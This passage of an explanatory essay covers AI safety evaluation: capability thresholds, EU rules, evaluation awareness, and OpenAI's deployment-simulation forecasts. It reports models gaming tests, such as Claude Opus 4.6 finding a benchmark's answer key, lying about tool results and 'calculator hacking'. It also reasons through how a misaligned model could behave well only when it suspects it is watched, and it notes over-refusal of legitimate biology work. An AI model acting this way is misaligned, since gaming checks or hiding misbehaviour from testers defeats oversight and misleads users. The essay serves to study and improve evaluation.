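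The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the newer wording requires that a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 called the change a clarification. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls it a weakening, because the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and assumes that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that matters.

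He objects to the first premise of the inability argument. A model that doubled the speed of a team that already had its experts would not replace any of them, but it might bring the team closer to a weapon. The distinction mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but still judged it to be below CB-2. That judgment would have been much harder to defend under the older wording.

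Anthropic also had outside evidence about Opus 5.5's effect on AI research. It reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and describes the external testing as consistent with its judgement. METR (2026) had ten working days of access and tested the model on five tasks. METR wrote the summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR also states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so its findings support Anthropic's estimate of the model's ability more directly than they support Anthropic's conclusion about the threshold.

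### What the European Union asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a way to meet them. The Code is voluntary, and developers may show compliance by other means. The rules applied to new models from August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may shape expectations elsewhere.

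The Code addresses the fourth premise in Appendix 3.2. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), this appendix requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their methods must match what potential misusers could do and the context in which people are expected to use the model. Examples of such methods include more computation during the test, better tools and harnesses, and fine-tuning.

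The requirement to match real misusers and real contexts is in effect a requirement of external validity. Under it, a developer can't cite a model's failure as evidence of inability if an ordinary attacker could get the model to succeed. But the "state of the art" changes, so meeting that standard on the day of the test doesn't establish the fifth premise, that later methods will make no difference.

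The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes another appendix, which requires independent external evaluators. A signatory is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows, partly through similar benchmark scores, that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied. The second exemption relies on the argument by comparison, and has the same weakness when the reference model's own case was doubtful.

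### Who should have to prove it

Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require each developer to publish its assumptions and justify them to outside experts. If the justification is inadequate, they say, development should stop, even if no test has found anything dangerous. The developer is in the best position to settle the question because it knows the model best, but it is also in the best position to bias the answer because it profits from the model's release and usually chooses the tests.

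Clymer and colleagues propose that a regulator read the developer's safety case alongside a "risk case" from an independent team assigned to argue that the system is dangerous. They take the idea from the inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, which criticised safety cases that did not prompt their readers to look for possible failures.

The objection is that developers can't prove a negative. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that many of their assumptions currently have no good justification, so a strict version of their rule would halt the development of advanced models whether or not they are dangerous. Qualified outside assessors are also few, and standards for judging their tests are still developing. Precaution also hinders ordinary users. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company cut the model's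 blocks on biology by about 85% because so many had stopped legitimate work, but kept the blocks on fields such as virology.

Some of this disagreement is about the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that releasing a capable model without extra safeguards would do k times as much harm as needlessly restricting an incapable one. Restriction is then the better choice whenever the probability p that the model is capable satisfies:

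> p > 1 / (k + 1)

If k is 20, the limit is 4.8%. The developer that reduced 20% to 2.4% through good elicitation can release its model freely, while the one left with 11% should restrict its model. If k is 1,000, the limit is 0.1% and both developers should restrict their models. People who fear a pandemic use a large k, and a biologist whose harmless question the model refused may use a smaller one.

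The answer also depends on what "restrict" means. Halting development is more drastic than adding a filter, so justifying it takes a higher probability of harm or a worse harm. Anthropic chose the less drastic precaution for Opus 5.5. It judged the model to be below CB-2 but still released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. If that judgement is wrong, the safeguards may still prevent the harm. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't rely on safeguards, because anyone can remove them, so it needs a much stronger inability argument before release.

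## Tests a model can recognise, and tests built from real use

A developer that calls a model too weak to cause harm assumes that the model did not fail its tests on purpose, and one that calls a model well behaved assumes that it would also behave well outside tests. Both assumptions are harder to defend when a model can tell a test from real use.

### Recognising, saying and acting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The term does not imply consciousness. A model may recognise a test without saying so or behaving differently. Its recognition makes the test results misleading only if it changes how the model behaves.

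Let a be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it takes a situation to be a test, and u the rate when it does not. Let r(test) and r(use) be the shares of tests and of real conversations that the model takes to be tests. If nothing else differs between tests and real use, then:

> Rate in tests − rate in use = (r(test) − r(use)) × (a − u)

If a and u are equal, the difference is zero, even for a model that recognises every test. But suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests. If it misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 5% of the time otherwise, it will misbehave in 1.4% of tests and 4.8% of real conversations. A developer with a limit of 2% would wrongly conclude from the tests that the model was within it.

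The bias can go in either direction:

| What the test measures | What the model does on recognising the test | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| How often it misbehaves | Behaves better than usual | Too low |
| How often it misbehaves | Behaves worse, since nothing real is at stake | Too high |
| What it can do | Holds back | Too low |
| What it can do | Exploits what it knows about the test | Too high |

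Claude Opus 4.6 exploited a test in this way while answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. Anthropic reported the incident in March 2026, and Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss it. The questions were oddly specific, and the model guessed that they came from a benchmark. It then worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. A real customer's question has no answer key, so this method would not have worked in real use.

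As Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, a model's recognition of a test does not undermine a claim that it can do something under the test's conditions. But it weakens a claim about how often the model will do so in use, and a claim that the rate stays below some limit may be false.

### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can recognise a test by asking the models directly. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. After each transcript they asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or from a product in use. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

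Each model's result is an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. Results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. A fixed set of questions from earlier work underestimated some models' results by up to 0.08.

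These results describe how well models recognise tests when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

The separation can be much sharper on a developer's own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. The reasons it gave were mostly obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally trying out the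 model or seeking help with school assignments.

Even then, a model cannot be sure it is being tested. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, and a model labelled 99% of tests and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, about 98% of the conversations it labelled as tests would be real.

Developers can remove cues that come from clumsy test design, but some cues come from the task itself. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably don't yet give to models. A model could therefore infer from the task that it is being tested, however realistic the files and messages look. To separate the two kinds of cue, the institute compared its tests with real coding sessions by its own staff.

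### What models say about it

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which says the rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives a rate of about 9% for one alignment test. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.7 recognises tests less often than Sonnet 4.5.

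Developers have already lost evidence because of high rates of evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

A model can recognise that it is being tested without mentioning it in its output, so low rates of such mentions are not reassuring either. Anthropic interpreted a model's internal activity and found signs of recognition on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding. It found them in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to the analysis.

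Heidari and colleagues looked for the same mismatch in six open models. They built a detector from differences in the models' internal activity across 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the detector separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it recognised a test, and the detector's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention one. The AUROCs probably overstate the detector's performance slightly, because they come from the best of many layers, some of which did worse than chance.

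### Does recognition change behaviour?

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link models' mentions of being tested with more refusals and higher safety scores. The link may not be causal, because a request that looks unusually dangerous might prompt both the suspicion of a test and the refusal. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found more refusals among responses whose reasoning returned to the subject of testing than among those whose reasoning did not, but it warns against inferring causation because the two groups probably differed in other ways.

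Experiments that change whether a model recognises a test provide better evidence. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model acted covertly more often when they removed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they added such reasoning. This supports the suspicion that part of the improvement from training depended on the model recognising the test. But as Vishwarupe and colleagues note, a test with that reasoning removed still differs from real use in many ways, so the experiment does not establish how often the model acts covertly outside tests.

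Anthropic did something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by weakening internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how weakening the feature for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention tests much less and misbehave more. A model that is worse at spotting such content might misbehave for other reasons too, so the result is only suggestive evidence that the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

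Other studies found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about testing in open reasoning models, the answers changed slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models.

Some evidence points to bias in the other direction. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models sometimes misbehave in tests to give researchers the behaviour the scenario seems to call for. Telling the models in the system prompt that they were in real use did not convince them. If this explanation is right, an alarming result from an obviously staged scenario may exaggerate the danger.

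The size of the effect evidently depends on the model and the behaviour, and a null result for small open models is weak evidence about a leading commercial model. A developer that relies on a safety test therefore needs to measure the effect in its own model.

### Recognising real use

Whether a model can recognise real use may matter more than whether it can recognise tests. Suppose a misaligned model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If it recognises each of 50 tests with an independent probability of 90%, it has a 0.5% chance of recognising them all, so its testers will very probably see it misbehave.

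A more cautious model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it was sure that it was in real use. It would pass all 50 tests, even without recognising any of them as a test, as long as none convinced it that it was in real use. If one real conversation in 10,000 did convince it, 10 million conversations would give it 1,000 opportunities to misbehave. Making tests more realistic does not solve this problem unless the tests also include whatever convinces the model that it is in real use.

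A model might pass its tests and still misbehave in real use without recognising either situation. If it misbehaved at random in one of every 50,000 conversations, it would have a 96% chance of completing 2,000 tests without misbehaving, and would then misbehave about 100 times in five million conversations. However, it would have to keep to that rate across separate conversations, and a plan to do so might appear in its written reasoning.

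These arguments concern what a capable and consistently misaligned model could do. The experiments on recognition don't show that any current model follows such a strategy. Even without one, a model that behaves better in exam-like settings can bias a test, and more realistic tests help reduce that bias.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make a test realistic is to build it from real use. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a method called deployment simulation, which works as follows:

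1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model that is now in use. Cut each one off after a message from the user, removing the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before, and add any to the list of known ones.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and have a grading model measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
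5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results.

The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than ordinary tests did. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real conversations. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 0.007% of the replays and 0.018% of real conversations, but in 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming.

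Replays may still contain traces of the old model. Li and colleagues found that conversations with Claude models looked more like real use to every model they asked than conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after the model under test had rewritten up to nine of the final messages. OpenAI used one GPT-5 model to replay another's conversations, so the problem was probably smaller than it would be between models from different companies.

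### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual tests include challenging prompts, which are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, and the challenging prompts predicted 7. Over all 27 comparisons, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

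Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties, because none of the models had produced extremist content on those prompts. The results therefore gave no basis for predicting whether such content would become more or less common. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times, a much smaller difference than when the ties are counted.

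The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Old model (GPT-5.2), observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
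| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automatic search would have found it before release if OpenAI had run the search then. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI puts the median error across all the releases at a factor of 1.5.

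The simulation's forecasts did not beat the simple assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, although Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that they would. The forecasts came closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they came closer for 8 of 11. But that comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong wherever there was a large change, and nobody knows before release where the large changes will be.

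The simulation forecast that the rates of eight kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 would differ from GPT-5.2's observed rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of them moved in the forecast direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, became more common although the simulation had forecast a fall. A developer, who has to start from the forecasts, therefore has reason to investigate any large forecast change but can't yet rely on a forecast of a large fall.

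OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but only the first of two sets was registered before the model's release. The team registered that set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The simulation's advantage over challenging prompts in forecasting rates was not statistically significant with the first set (p = 0.13). It was just significant with the second (p = 0.047), after the team had corrected an error in the rival forecasts. The paper reports all of this, including a correction that made its own method look worse.

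To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Because the users' messages were the ones it had received in real use, any difference from the observed rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could therefore improve the forecasts considerably, at least for models as similar as these.

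### When the model uses tools

A replay is harder when the model uses tools as well as writing text. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network hundreds of times in one task. The files have changed since the original session, and an untested model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, and gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had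 all of it. Guessing would give 50%.

The result is impressive, but the team had tuned the simulation over eight rounds against that same judge. A newer model might detect something the judge missed. A realistic response can also be wrong about what would have happened next. If an agent deletes a shared database, the harm depends on who was using it, and a model that invents plausible error messages has no information about those users.

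### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could instead use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real ChatGPT use.

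The predictions were useful but rough. About 95% of them were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the main study, which covered three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Predictions based on WildChat were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

The predictions were worst for tasks involving tools. Sheahan and Carroll identified six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly concern such tasks, including falsely claiming to have completed the work. The errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is unsurprising, since WildChat consists largely of short chats from before people used models as agents.

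They also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This is odd because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour, such as deception and undermining oversight, while many WildChat conversations are trivial. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chats may reveal something about serious risks, or that everyday faults may largely determine Petri's scores too, but they don't know which is right. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though an older OpenAI judge gave almost the same ranking.

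### What a replay leaves out

Replays are a poor way to look for rare events. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Red-teaming and the statistical methods for rare failures are still needed for anything rarer.

A replay also stops after one reply, so it leaves out what the user does next. The user may ask for something more ambitious after a better answer, or act on a false one. Early experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts. But those forecasts concern faults within a single reply, so they would not cover a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation.

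The more a new model differs from the old one, the less we can learn from old conversations about how people will use it. For example, users don't ask a model to manage a bank account until it has access to one. The four GPT-5 models were similar enough that changes in users' messages caused fairly small errors, but Williams and colleagues say this is not evidence about what would happen if models' capabilities changed suddenly.

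Privacy narrows the sample further, because OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It also automatically removed identifying information. The main study left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts and the interface that other companies' software uses. The invented firm would probably reach the model through one of those excluded routes, so the forecasts would not cover its use. It could instead replay its own past fault reports, if it kept them with the code from that time.

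### Checking forecasts after release

Unlike most safety tests, deployment simulation makes predictions that can later be found to be wrong. Checking them reliably depends on good monitoring. Rates of misbehaviour vary from week to week even when the model stays the same. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more while one model was in use than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed system prompts during that time. A comparison based on a single fortnight may therefore attribute to the model a difference that has another cause.

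A match between forecast and outcome also does not show that either is right, because the same graders measure both. If a grader misses half the fabricated facts, the forecast and the measured outcome will both be half the true rate, and they will still match. Some graders also rely on reading the model's reasoning, so they would miss more if future models reasoned less openly.

For now, OpenAI chooses the categories, writes the graders, holds the conversation data and reports the errors. It published several results unflattering to its own method, which is a good sign, but outsiders cannot check the rates. They could check more if developers publicly registered their forecasts before each release and let an independent auditor grade a sample of the real conversations afterwards.
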